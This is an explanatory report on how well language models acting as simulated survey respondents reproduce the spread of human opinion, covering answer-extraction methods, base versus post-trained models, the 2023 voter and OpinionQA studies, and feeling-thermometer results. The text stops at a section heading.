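# How well language models reproduce the diversity of human responses, and whether retrieved evidence helps

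## How a language model is asked to answer as someone else

A simulated respondent is a large language model that answers questions as a described person would. The description can be as brief as an age and a political party, or as detailed as the transcript of a long interview. Because a few thousand such answers look much like a survey dataset, researchers also use the terms "silicon samples" and "synthetic respondents". A digital twin is a simulated respondent whose description comes from data about one real person and whose answers the researcher checks against that person's own.

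Simulated respondents appeal mainly because they save money. Gligorić, in *Valid Survey Response Simulations*, puts the price of a four-week survey at $20,000 and proposes cheap rehearsals, such as trying several wordings of a question on simulated respondents before asking people. Market researchers have gone beyond rehearsals. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, describe a method that PyMC Labs developed with Colgate-Palmolive to predict which personal-care products people would buy, and note that the industry body Esomar has issued guidance for buyers of synthetic data. Political campaigns are another possible market. Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, interviewed a researcher who had studied when parties can use focus groups of simulated voters.

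Most of these uses depend on variety. People of the same age, party and education disagree with one another, which is largely why focus groups are worth running. Researchers have to test how much of that disagreement simulated answers reproduce, and whether adding human evidence to the prompt restores more of it.

### From next words to survey answers

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced silicon sampling, gives an example in which "home" is more likely than "bananas" after "Can you come" but less likely after "Can you eat". In symbols, the model computes p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), the probability of the next token given all the tokens before it.

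To get a survey answer from a language model, a researcher gives it the question with lettered options and looks up the probability of each letter. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) ignore every other continuation and rescale the letter probabilities to sum to one. If A has probability 0.30, B 0.15 and C 0.05, dividing each by their total of 0.50 gives 60% for A, 30% for B and 10% for C.

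A persona prompt describes the person the model is to answer as, and so changes the text from which the model predicts its answer. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) uses a template modelled on the one by Argyle and colleagues. It states the person's race, ideology, party, churchgoing, age, gender and home state in the first person and ends with the unfinished sentence "In the 2016 presidential election, I voted for", so the next token gives the vote. Changing the party a few sentences earlier can shift probability from one candidate to the other. Santurkar and colleagues supplied the same information as the answer to an earlier multiple-choice question, as a short biography, or as an instruction to pretend to be a member of the group. *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) adds background on the survey, further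 conditions such as the person's electricity use, a statement of the task and a required answer format to the profile.

One persona yields one kind of person, so a simulated population also needs the right mix of personas. Text from the internet does not have that mix. Argyle and colleagues therefore take the personas from the participants of a representative survey. If B stands for a backstory and V for a vote, the estimate is

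P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backstories.

The survey determines P(B), the distribution of backstories, and the model supplies only P(V | B), how a person with a given backstory votes. Weighting by P(B) corrects for an unrepresentative mix of people, but not for the model's errors about how people with some backstories vote, which turn out to cause most of the trouble.

### Probabilities, draws and top answers

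A researcher might want a thousand simulated respondents who share the persona above, for which answers A, B and C have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. The researcher can use the probabilities directly, counting each respondent as 0.6 of an A, 0.3 of a B and 0.1 of a C. The researcher can also sample, drawing one answer per respondent at random with those probabilities, which produces roughly 600 As, 300 Bs and 100 Cs. If the software instead picks the most likely answer each time, all thousand respondents choose A and the minority opinions are lost.

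A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. The software divides the logarithms of the probabilities by a number T, then converts the results back into probabilities that sum to 1. At T = 1, the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5, the 60, 30 and 10 percent become 78, 20 and 2. As T approaches 0, the probability of the top answer approaches 100 percent. In *RADIUS*, Łajewska, Davidson and colleagues (2026) ran a thousand personas at temperature 0 so that others could reproduce the results. Any disagreement among the personas therefore had to come from differences between their prompts.

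Another method is to have the model write the percentages as text. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared this method with the others by having a model simulate flips of a biased coin whose chance of landing heads was given in the prompt. The probabilities of the tokens H and T were far from that chance, while written percentages and written sequences of 30 flips came close. Opinion questions gave a similar result. GPT-4 assigned an average of 23% of a group's answers to the wrong options with written percentages and 55% with token probabilities, which is worse than spreading the answers evenly over the options (36%).

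The same model can look well or badly informed about a group depending on how the researcher extracts the answer. Ahnert and colleagues found the same sensitivity in 32 million simulated answers from ten models. They reversed the order of the options, or replaced the text of the options with letters, and checked whether each simulated person still gave the same answer. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the larger models scored 0.27 when the answer came from first-token probabilities and 0.74 when the software forced the model to output exactly one valid option. Some of the contradictions in this literature may simply come from differences in how researchers extract answers.

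A model that writes percentages for how a group would divide, though, is no longer answering as anyone in the group. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) calls giving the percentages estimation and answering as a member of the group emulation. An estimate may be enough for someone who wants to know how Democrats split on a tax question, but it provides no respondents to interview and doesn't show which opinions the same person holds.

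### Base models and post-training

Which method works best depends on how the developer trained the model. Pre-training teaches a model to predict what comes next in books, articles, code and forum threads, and produces a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a base model to an author who must work out the characters to continue their story. In post-training, the developer turns the base model into an assistant by adjusting it on dialogues between a user and an assistant, often guided by human ratings, so that helpful and accurate replies become more likely and harmful ones less likely. A base model continues a persona prompt as the opening of a document, whereas a post-trained model treats it as an instruction for the assistant to play someone else. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that playing one character through another may reduce the variety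 of responses, but they leave open the simpler explanation that post-training makes outputs less random.

Their own comparison used three base models and the post-trained version of each, on 59 economic questions from a Pew survey. The base models came closer to the human distribution when answering as individuals, while the post-trained models were generally better at stating that distribution. In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models on 20 datasets and found that instruction tuning, a common form of post-training, improved predictions on questions where people largely agree and worsened them where people are divided.

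### Four levels of comparison

The crudest comparison is of toplines, the share of the whole population that gives each answer. A simulation can identify the most popular answer but get its share wrong. Łajewska and colleagues put a question from the long-running US General Social Survey, about sexual relations between two adults of the same sex, to a thousand simulated respondents built from online purchase histories. The most popular answer among human respondents was chosen by 998 of the simulated respondents but only 55% of the humans.

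Besides the overall result for a population, a simulation should reproduce two kinds of difference involving groups. The between-group gap is the difference between the average answers of, say, Democrats and Republicans. The within-group spread is how much Democrats differ from other Democrats. A simulation may widen the gap while shrinking the spread, and the two errors can offset each other in the population as a whole.

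A third level concerns relations between answers. If half of a population answers yes to two questions and the other half answers no to both, each question has a topline of 50%. A simulation that draws the two answers independently gets both toplines right, but half of its respondents answer yes to one question and no to the other, which no real person does. Researchers usually check this level by comparing correlations between pairs of questions. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compare whole answer profiles instead. They find the most similar simulated respondent for each human, then compare the distances for the badly matched humans with the distances among the humans themselves. A ratio of one between these distances means that the simulated sample covers the human respondents about as well as a second human sample would.

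The last level is individual accuracy, which is how often the simulated answer matches that of the person the prompt describes. The figure means little without a constant-guess baseline. If 70% of people say yes, a program that answers yes for everybody scores 70% without using any information about them. Accuracy also has a ceiling, because a persona prompt leaves out most information about a person. In the 2016 American election data, one of the hardest cases Ahnert and colleagues found was an extremely conservative, strong Republican from Texas who reported voting for Clinton, which no sensible prediction from that profile would get right. Gligorić finds the same limit in diet records, where women of the same age band, weight band and ethnicity, none on a special diet, report daily energy intakes spread along a scale from 500 to 2,500 kilocalories.

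A model that got every individual right would also be right at the other three levels. But success at the top level does not guarantee success at any level below it, as a small calculation shows.

### A correct total made of wrong groups

Suppose two groups of equal size answer a yes/no question. Among the real people, 60% of the first group and 40% of the second say yes. Among their simulated versions, 90% of the first group and 10% of the second say yes. The overall share is 50% in both cases, so comparing only the totals shows no error, even though the simulation is off by 30 percentage points for each group and widens the gap between them from 20 points to 80.

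Splitting the variance into within-group and between-group parts measures how far group membership determines the answer. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the variance within a group where a share p says yes is p(1 − p). For the people, this is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in both groups. The between-group part is the average squared distance of the group means from the overall mean, here (0.6 − 0.5)² = 0.01, which brings the total to 0.25. For the simulated respondents, the within-group part is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the between-group part is (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.16.

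| | People | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Yes in first group | 60% | 90% |
| Yes in second group | 40% | 10% |
| Topline | 50% | 50% |
| Within-group variance | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Between-group variance | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Share explained by group | 4% | 64% |

The total variance is also identical, so a check of overall spread would miss the exaggeration too. Individual accuracy is a worse check, because the exaggerated simulation scores higher than a faithful one. A simulated member of the first group matches a randomly chosen real member 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the time. A faithful copy of the group, saying yes in 60% of cases, would match only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. Tuning a simulation for individual accuracy alone therefore pushes it to exaggerate a group's majority answer.

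The percentages are invented, but real ones look similar. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that, in General Social Survey data, political views explain about 10% of the variation in people's attitudes to gender roles and 60 to 69% of the variation in simulated answers. Instead of a single trait, Suchecki and Florès used full personas built from 14,000 respondents in 28 European Social Survey countries. The persona explained 19% of the variance in the people's answers, about 70% in those of Gemini 2.5 Flash and 73% in those of GPT-5-mini. This share can rise because the groups' answers move apart or because answers within each group become more alike. The two usually happen together on a yes/no question but need not on a rating scale, so it helps to see the variance between groups and within them as well as the share.

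### Measuring the distance between two distributions

When a question has more than two options, a researcher needs one number for how far the simulated distribution is from the human one. The simplest is total variation distance, the share of answers that must change for the two distributions to match. The GPT-4 figures above use this measure. It doesn't depend on how far apart the options are. Santurkar and colleagues point out that if everyone answers "A great deal", a model that always answers "A fair amount" gets the same total variation distance as one that always answers "Not at all".

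Wasserstein distance corrects this by accounting for how far the simulated answers must move to match the human distribution. Suppose people choose options 1 to 4 in shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. If a simulation gives 20, 50, 20 and 10 percent, 20% of its answers must move one step, from option 2 to option 1, so the distance is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. If another gives 20, 30, 20 and 30 percent, 20% of its answers must move three steps, from option 4 to option 1, so the distance is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. Total variation is 0.2 in both cases. Santurkar and colleagues divide the Wasserstein distance by its largest possible value (3 for four options) and subtract the result from 1, so a perfect match scores 1 and these two simulations score 0.93 and 0.80. Total variation is the usual choice for options without an order, such as a list of parties, because there are no steps to count.

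For the two groups above, the Wasserstein distance is 0 for the topline and 0.3 for each group, so calculating it only for the topline would miss the error within each group.

### Adding human evidence to the prompt

The persona prompts described so far supply a few facts, and the model fills in the rest from its training. Retrieval-augmented conditioning, an application of the widely used technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), adds evidence when the model answers. The evidence comes from a collection that might hold past survey records, interview transcripts or research papers. A search program looks for the items most relevant to the persona and the question, typically by comparing numerical representations of the texts (embeddings) and sometimes by re-sorting the best matches (reranking). The top few items go into the prompt with the question, and the model answers as before.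 For a retired nurse and a question about pensions, these items might be the records of five other retired health workers.

Persona prompts and retrieval both work by changing the text before the blank, which changes the probabilities the model gives to possible answers. Neither changes the model. Fine-tuning uses human answers to change the model's parameters, while statistical correction adjusts the results afterwards without changing the model.

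Meister and colleagues tested a simple method related to this. Before the model estimated how a group would answer a question, they gave it the five most similar questions and the group's real answer distributions for them. Such evidence can at best correct the model's picture of the group. Records of several similar people could also show how much such people disagree, provided that the search doesn't return only near-copies of the typical case. The model can distinguish a particular retired nurse from others only if the collection contains something about that nurse.

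Adding material to a prompt does not always improve the answers. Zhao and colleagues included five worked examples in their prompts, mainly to show the model what an answer should look like. Across the 2023 and 2024 models they tested, average accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 44.5% to 45.3%, while the score for numerical answers fell slightly.

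## The first American tests in 2023: simulated voters and OpinionQA

The first large American tests of simulated respondents used no retrieval, and their conclusions were nearly opposite. Argyle and colleagues, political and computer scientists at Brigham Young University, circulated their paper in September 2022 and published it in *Political Analysis* in 2023. They concluded that researchers studying American politics could "confidently" explore hypotheses on simulated samples before paying for human ones. In March 2023, Santurkar and colleagues at Stanford University found that most of the models they tested, when given no persona, matched American public opinion only about as well as Democrats match Republicans on climate change. They also found that persona prompts improved the match only modestly. Both teams tested davinci, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, so the choice of model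 cannot fully explain the disagreement.

### Voters built from survey records

Argyle and colleagues argued that a language model trained on text by many kinds of people has many biases, rather than the one fixed slant people often attribute to it, and that the right prompt can bring out those of a particular group. They coined the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how closely the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model match those in a range of human groups. They did not expect the model to reproduce a specific person.

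They proposed four criteria for fidelity. Under the "Social Science Turing Test", people should be unable to tell generated answers from human ones. Backward continuity means a reader can infer the persona's main traits from the answer. Forward continuity means the answer follows naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content. Pattern correspondence, the most demanding, requires ideas, demographics and behaviour to be related in the simulated data as they are in human data. They set no numerical thresholds and asked instead for repeated support across datasets, measures and groups.

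To test whether people could tell GPT-3's answers from human ones, the researchers returned to an earlier survey in which Americans had listed four words describing Democrats and four describing Republicans. They turned each participant's traits into a first-person backstory and had GPT-3 complete the lists. For one strong Republican persona, GPT-3 described Democrats as "liberal", "socialist", "communist" and "atheist". Then 2,873 people judged 7,675 lists from both sources. They thought humans had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's, compared with 33% by chance, so the simulated lists were recognisably partisan, though a little less so than the real ones. This is easier to pass than a full Turing test, because four words contain few clues to their origin.

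The best-known result is about voting. Argyle and colleagues used the American National Election Studies, a major academic survey that records people's backgrounds and whom they voted for. For participants in 2012, 2016 and 2020, they wrote backstories from up to ten facts, including party, ideology, interest in politics and feelings about the American flag. They then compared the probabilities the model gave to Republican and Democratic continuations, counting "Donald" and "conservative" as Republican along with "Trump", and recorded a Republican vote when the Republican probability exceeded 0.5.

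On average, GPT-3 gave the Republican candidate 39.1% in 2012, 43.2% in 2016 and 47.2% in 2020, compared with 40.4%, 47.7% and 41.2% among the participants. To compare the votes person by person, the team used the tetrachoric correlation, which treats each two-way choice as the result of a hidden, continuous leaning and estimates how strongly the two sets of leanings are correlated. The table gives this correlation, with the share of matching votes in brackets.

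| | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | 0.90 (85%) | 0.92 (87%) | 0.94 (89%) |
| Strong partisans | 0.99 (97%) | 1.00 (97%) | 1.00 (97%) |
| Independents who lean to a party | 0.90 (85%) | 0.93 (87%) | 0.95 (89%) |
| Weak partisans | 0.73 (74%) | 0.71 (74%) | 0.84 (82%) |
| Pure independents | 0.31 (59%) | 0.41 (62%) | 0.02 (53%) |

GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so the 2020 figures do not come from text about that election. The failure on pure independents didn't surprise the team, because political scientists already knew that these people were the most conflicted about the two parties, the least interested in politics and the least likely to vote.

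A further study tested pattern correspondence on twelve items from the 2016 survey, including education, ideology and feelings about the flag. Each prompt imitated an interview and gave a real person's answers to eleven questions, and GPT-3 supplied the twelfth. Argyle and colleagues measured the association between each pair of items with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. The human and simulated values differed by 0.026 on average. This is strong evidence that GPT-3 could fit a missing answer to a real profile. Generating all twelve answers is harder, because an early mistake becomes part of the profile used for later answers.

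The team saw the method as a cheap way to prepare studies of people, and generating the word lists had cost $29. It has since focused more on the limits of drawing conclusions about people from language models. *Arti-“fickle” Intelligence* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) uses the validation of model output as its main example of the problems researchers face when they do this.

### A test built from 1,498 opinion questions

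Santurkar and colleagues instead wanted to know whose opinions chatbots were expressing on contested subjects. They built OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center conducted with its American Trends Panel. The questions cover subjects such as guns, privacy, health and personal relationships. Pew also records who its respondents are, so the team could calculate how the whole public and each of 60 groups, such as Democrats, widowed people or people over 65, had answered every question.

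They put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, at first without any persona. Representativeness is a model's average score on their Wasserstein-based scale, where 1 means its answers match the public's perfectly. They excluded refusals from the calculation because "refused" can't be ranked on a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all". To score how well a model represents a particular group, they compared its answers with that group's instead of the whole public's.

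All 60 human groups were closer to the general public than any of the models were. The base models came closest to people with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's post-trained models came closest to liberal, educated and wealthy people. This profile is similar to that of the workers whose ratings OpenAI said it had used in training. All nine models were far from people over 65, the widowed and frequent churchgoers.

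Post-training shifted the answers towards liberals only in relative terms, because it moved them away from every group, and furthest from conservatives. The post-trained text-davinci-003 scored 0.72 with liberals and 0.66 with very conservative people, so its answers did lean left, but the base model davinci scored 0.77 with the same liberals. The scores fell because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rate above 99%. When Santurkar and colleagues exaggerated each group's most common answers and compared again, text-davinci-003 matched the exaggerated liberals and moderates well.

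They then prompted the models to answer 500 contentious questions as members of 22 groups. They tried three ways of describing the group and kept whichever worked best for each question, which favours the models. Most models moved somewhat closer to the group in the prompt. But scores tended to rise by similar amounts for all groups, so the groups that a model had represented badly before still scored lower than the others.

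### Party and the vote

Much of GPT-3's success in predicting votes depends on party affiliation. In 2020, agreement fell as party ties weakened, from 97% among strong partisans to 53% among pure independents, barely better than chance. Argyle and colleagues also tested which facts mattered by removing some from the 2016 backstories. Party predicted the vote better than ideology did, and adding some facts, such as the home state, slightly reduced accuracy. But GPT-3 also used facts other than party. With party and ideology both removed, the remaining eight facts together predicted votes better than any one of them alone.

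Most opinions follow party less closely than votes do, so a group's majority answer is a much poorer guide to what its members think. If 97% of a group vote for their party's candidate and a simulation has all of them do so, it gets the distribution wrong by 3 percentage points. If the same group splits 60 to 40 on a tax question and the simulation gives everyone the majority answer, the error is 40 points. A model that had learned only what most members of each group think would therefore do very well in an election study and badly on OpinionQA.

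The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because neither team asked the same simulated people about both votes and policy and scored the answers on one scale. The word lists and the interview study go beyond voting, but the lists are about the parties themselves, and most of the attitudes in the interviews are also political. Later work by Hu and colleagues fits the explanation. They found that post-training helps on questions where people largely agree and hurts where they are divided, and strong partisans of the same party largely agree on how to vote.

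### Two forgiving measures

The two teams also measured different things. Argyle and colleagues turned every probability into a vote at 0.5, so they treated a persona with a 55% chance of voting Republican like one with a 99% chance. Their correlations show whether GPT-3 predicted people's votes correctly, and would barely change if it gave every hesitant voter a probability near 0% or 100%. A lack of spread lowers a score on OpinionQA, but this test cannot detect it. Bisbee and colleagues later found that problem in a study of election surveys, even though the averages were accurate.

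Putting GPT-3's vote shares on the OpinionQA scale shows how much the measure matters. With two options, the score is 1 minus the difference between the simulated and human shares, which gives 0.99 for 2012, 0.96 for 2016 and 0.94 for 2020. These scores look far better than any in OpinionQA, where the best for ideological and income groups were about 0.83. But a simulation that split every vote evenly would score 0.90, 0.98 and 0.91, beating GPT-3 in 2016. Matching the overall vote shares in a close election is therefore weak evidence that GPT-3 can simulate voters, and the case for it has to rest on the person-by-person comparison.

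The same arithmetic is a problem for OpinionQA. Suppose people choose four ordered options in shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. A model that always gives each option 25 percent has a Wasserstein distance of 0.5 out of a possible 3 and scores 0.83. A model that always gives the most popular answer has a distance of 1 and scores 0.67. The real scores are similar, so high representativeness may have meant little more than spreading the answers evenly. The small base model ada scored between 0.79 and 0.83 with the ideological and income groups, higher than the much larger davinci, while text-davinci-003 scored between 0.66 and 0.72.

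Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) tested this suspicion in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* by putting 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models. The order and labels of the options strongly affected the answers, and the models tended to favour the letter A. When the researchers averaged each model's answers over many orderings of the options, the base models' answers were spread almost equally across the options, even on a question about having given birth in the past year, to which most people answer no. GPT-4 came closest to the human data, but its answers were nearer to that data than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

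This may explain why the base models seemed to resemble certain groups. If a model's answers are close to even, it will appear closest to whichever group is most evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the groups in question, low-income people, moderates, Protestants and Catholics, were the most evenly divided within their categories on Pew's questions, while people over 65 and the widowed were the least. The ranking may therefore reflect how evenly each group is divided more than the text the models learned from. Dominguez-Olmedo's team suspected that the liberal lean of the post-trained models might also come from ordering effects. That is less certain, since Santurkar and colleagues had shuffled the options as a check and reported that their results held.

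If anything, the criticism strengthens the case that the models did poorly on OpinionQA, because some of their apparent agreement with the public required no knowledge of public opinion. It applies mainly to questions asked without a persona, so it does not undermine the vote correlations.

### Base models against post-trained ones

Post-training is the most popular explanation for the conflict, but the OpinionQA results show that it is incomplete. The davinci model, which had done so well with voters, scored between 0.77 and 0.80 with the ideological and income groups, above text-davinci-003 but below what an even split earns in the example above. Post-training can help explain why some models in OpinionQA did worse than others, but not why davinci, which had none, also had trouble with opinions. The persona prompts may matter too, since Argyle and colleagues gave up to ten facts about a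 person, whereas the OpinionQA prompts named a single group.

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version isolates the effect of post-training. *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025), by a group that includes most of the team behind the voter study, compared six such pairs of open models. Each prompt combined an identity with an attitude, such as a gay person who dislikes straight people, and left the model to complete the opinion. Given the same unfinished sentence, post-trained models moralised in about 40% of their replies and commented as an AI assistant in two thirds, while base models did either in about 1%. An instruction not to editorialise helped, but assistant commentary still appeared in almost a quarter of the replies.

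Even with that instruction, the post-trained models softened the opinions. A third of the prompts specified dislike, and about a third of the base models' replies were negative, compared with 9% of the post-trained models' replies. The post-trained models' replies also agreed with the attitude in the prompt nearly 20 percentage points less often than the base models' did. Political party was an exception, because for partisan personas the two kinds of model hardly differed in how often they gave an opinion or stayed consistent with the prompt. A test that relies on party, like the vote study, may therefore miss much of what post-training does elsewhere.

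Lyman and colleagues also repeated the four-word task and found that post-training improved some aspects of fidelity, in the broad sense of the four criteria, but worsened others. Post-trained models were better at supplying four words and then stopping. Their lists usually made the writer's party easier to identify and mentioned social groups about as often as people's lists did. But the lists were less extreme than the human ones, and they largely erased people's tendency to use more negative and extreme words for Republicans than for Democrats.

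Hu and colleagues traced a similar mixture to two opposing effects of post-training: the models follow the instruction to simulate a group better, but they concentrate their answers too much. They read token probabilities from the base models but asked the post-trained ones to write percentages, which complicates the comparison. Grief-Albert and colleagues avoided this problem by having both kinds of model answer in free text and using another language model to sort the replies into Pew's four options. On the OpinionQA scale, their average errors correspond to scores of about 0.85 to 0.86 for the three base models and 0.77 to 0.81 for the post-trained versions. The base models therefore did slightly better than an even split across the options, which scores 0.81, and the post-trained models at best equalled it.

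The post-trained models in that comparison ran at a temperature of 1.5, which should have made their answers more varied, but their replies were still 8 to 14 times as similar in wording as those of the base models. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) show why raising the temperature does so little in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They asked GPT-4o to draw single answers from distributions stated in the prompt. Told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, it answered A in all 200 calls. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of calls. For some of the stated distributions, the model favored the leading option so strongly that a 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, and the software allows at most 2.

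To locate the cause, Jang and colleagues turned to open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured the total variation distance between the stated distribution and 200 draws. The base models averaged about 0.20 and their post-trained versions between 0.34 and 0.54. In the OLMo-2 family, whose developers released a version from every stage, the error grew with each one:

| Stage of training | Average error |
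|---|---|
| Base model | 0.24 |
| After learning from example replies | 0.32 |
| After learning from preferences between replies | 0.41 |
| After learning from rewards for verifiably correct answers | 0.44 |

Further training alone does not have this effect. A version of the Qwen2.5 base model trained on trillions of additional tokens, mostly code, had an error of 0.17, compared with 0.20 for the original and 0.54 for the version trained to follow instructions. The team also added varying fractions of the parameter changes from instruction training to a base model, and the error increased with the fraction. Together, these results are strong evidence that post-training narrows the answers, at least in small models. OpenAI has not released a base version of GPT-4o, so outside researchers cannot run the same comparison on it.

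Jang and colleagues came closest to reconciling the two 2023 studies in another experiment, which applied the voter study's silicon sampling to 100 questions from OpinionQA. GPT-4o answered each question as 100 different personas with six traits, including party, age and education. The total variation distance from the Pew results was 0.46. Drawing the personas from the people who had answered each question did not help (0.48), so a better mix of personas does not make up for the concentration of answers. When the team put the same question to the same persona 50 times, the answer never varied in 57% of cases. Yet when GPT-4o estimated what percentage of the public would give each answer, the distance fell to 0.22, so the model had much of the variety that its individual answers lacked.

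Changing the prompt can bring out some of it. Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona between calls, which reduced the distance from 0.46 to 0.36. The differences between Democratic and Republican personas also moved closer to those in the Pew data, with the correlation across questions rising from 0.57 to 0.68, which suggests that the changes did more than add noise. The method uses the sensitivity to order that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had identified as a flaw, and it is still considerably less accurate than asking for the percentages.

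## Feeling thermometers: correct averages with too little spread

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee et al. (2024) used the feeling thermometer to measure the lack of spread in simulated answers directly. OpinionQA penalised this lack of spread without measuring it, and the voter study could not detect it. On a feeling thermometer, people rate a group from 0 (cold) through 50 (neutral) to 100 (warm). Like Argyle and colleagues, Bisbee et al. used the American National Election Studies, and they simulated respondents to match 7,530 people who took part in 2016 or 2020. Their model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which ran ChatGPT in 2023, so the exact figures no longer describe current models. But later studies have found too little disagreement in much newer models too.

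### Ratings of eleven groups

Each prompt stated the year and ten facts about a survey participant: age, marital status, race, gender, education, income, ideology, party, voter registration and interest in politics. The model rated 16 groups, such as Muslims, liberals and the Republican Party. The team ran each prompt 30 times at a temperature of 1 and collected about 3.6 million ratings. The human survey covered 11 of the 16 groups.

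Ranking the groups from coldest to warmest by average rating gave largely the same order in both samples, and every simulated average was within one standard deviation of the human one. That is a generous standard, because a standard deviation on these questions is around 20 points. For individual people, the typical error was roughly 15 to 35 points, depending on the group they were rating, their party and the version of the prompt.

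Dividing the sample by party and race revealed larger errors. Simulated Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did, and the differences between simulated and human ratings reached 10 to 20 points. Simulated Republicans were also too extreme, especially Black Republicans. Anyone relying on these ratings would have overestimated how hostile American society was.

The simulated ratings also varied much less than the human ones, most clearly for racial and religious groups. Bisbee et al. calculated the spread from a single run per person, so the difference was not caused by averaging each person's 30 runs. They considered this an easy test because the subject was American politics, the survey was well known and both elections took place before the model's training data ended. The model did worse on other questions and in other countries.

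### Regressions with different conclusions

Political scientists usually care more about who gives high or low ratings than about the average. They estimate this with a regression, in which each coefficient measures how much the rating changes with one trait when the others stay the same. Bisbee et al. ran 22 regressions, one for each group and election year, on both the human and the simulated ratings. Of the coefficients from the simulated data, 48% differed significantly from their human counterparts, and 32% of those (about 15% of all the coefficients) had the opposite sign.

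The 48% needs careful interpretation, because about 5% of coefficients would differ at this significance level even in a perfect simulation, and in a sample of thousands a small difference can be significant. The changes of sign are harder to dismiss, because a researcher might conclude from them, for example, that older people like a group more when they actually like it less. The coefficients for ideology were the most accurate. Those for party mostly had the right sign but tended to be too large, and those for traits such as age, race, gender and income were far less accurate.

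The problem persists in newer models. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, fitted regressions to simulated respondents and used them to predict real people's performance scores from their attitudes and engagement. The average R², the share of variance explained, was −0.14. A negative value means that predicting the average score for everyone would have been more accurate. Regressions fitted to human data had an average R² 0.42 higher, or about 0.28.

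### Wording and date

To test how much the results depended on the prompt, Bisbee et al. removed either the political or the demographic facts from it. Removing the demographic facts hardly changed the average error, but removing the political ones increased it sharply for parties, ideological groups, Muslims, and gays and lesbians, though not for most racial and religious groups. The main prompts addressed the model as "you", and changing this to "I" made the ratings less polarised but less accurate overall.

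The team also ran a simpler prompt in April, June and July 2023. The June ratings were close to the April ones, with a difference no larger than chance would produce. On June 25, OpenAI updated the default version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the July ratings followed the line

July rating = 19 + 0.75 × April rating.

An April rating of 0 therefore corresponded to an average of 19 in July, and a rating of 100 to an average of 94. The simulated ratings had become noticeably warmer within three months, although they represented the same people. OpenAI kept the earlier version available only until September 2023, so nobody can repeat the original experiment exactly.

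### A survey of 16 people

Too little spread is especially harmful when researchers use simulated answers to plan a survey, as Argyle and colleagues had proposed. Bisbee et al. gave an example about affective polarisation, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one. The gap averaged 47.4 points in 2012, and a researcher might want to know how many people to survey to find out whether it has changed. For an 80% chance of detecting a change at the usual 5% significance level, the number is roughly

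n ≈ 7.85 × (σ / δ)²,

where δ is the size of the change and σ the standard deviation of the gap among people. In the human data, the change was 7.8 points and the standard deviation 31.4, which gives 127 people. In the simulated data, the change was 12.5 and the standard deviation 16.1, which gives 13. The published figures are 129 and 16, slightly higher, as one would expect after a correction for small samples. For a 99% chance of detection, they are 299 and 35.

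The smaller standard deviation alone cuts the required sample by a factor of 3.8, and the exaggerated change cuts it by a further factor of 2.6. A researcher who trusted the simulation and surveyed 16 people would have only about a 15% chance of detecting the real change.

Simulating more respondents does not help, because it narrows the margin of error without reducing the bias. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) reuses the same simulated ratings to estimate the public's average rating of various groups. Confidence intervals that should have contained the human average 85% of the time contained it only 3% of the time. A simulated average can look close to the human one on a chart and still differ from it by far more than the reported margin of error.

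### How the likeliest answer removes disagreement

The loss of spread could arise because a model gives every member of a group the most likely answer for that group. Suppose that 60% of one group and 40% of another group of the same size say yes to a question. The model would then answer yes for everyone in the first group and no for everyone in the second. This removes all disagreement within the groups and widens the gap between them from 20 points to 100, while the overall share of yes answers and the total variance stay the same.

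The same rule hides differences between groups whose majorities agree, although it exaggerates them when the majorities disagree. If 60% of one group and 80% of the other say yes, everyone in both simulated groups says yes, and the real difference of 20 points disappears. The overall share is also wrong, at 100% instead of 70%.

A simulation can match the average rating on a feeling thermometer by giving everyone the typical answer. If Democrats' ratings of some group average 30 with a standard deviation of 20, a simulation in which every Democrat answers 30 has the right average but a standard deviation of zero. Bisbee et al. found a less extreme version of this pattern in real simulations.

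### When random draws help

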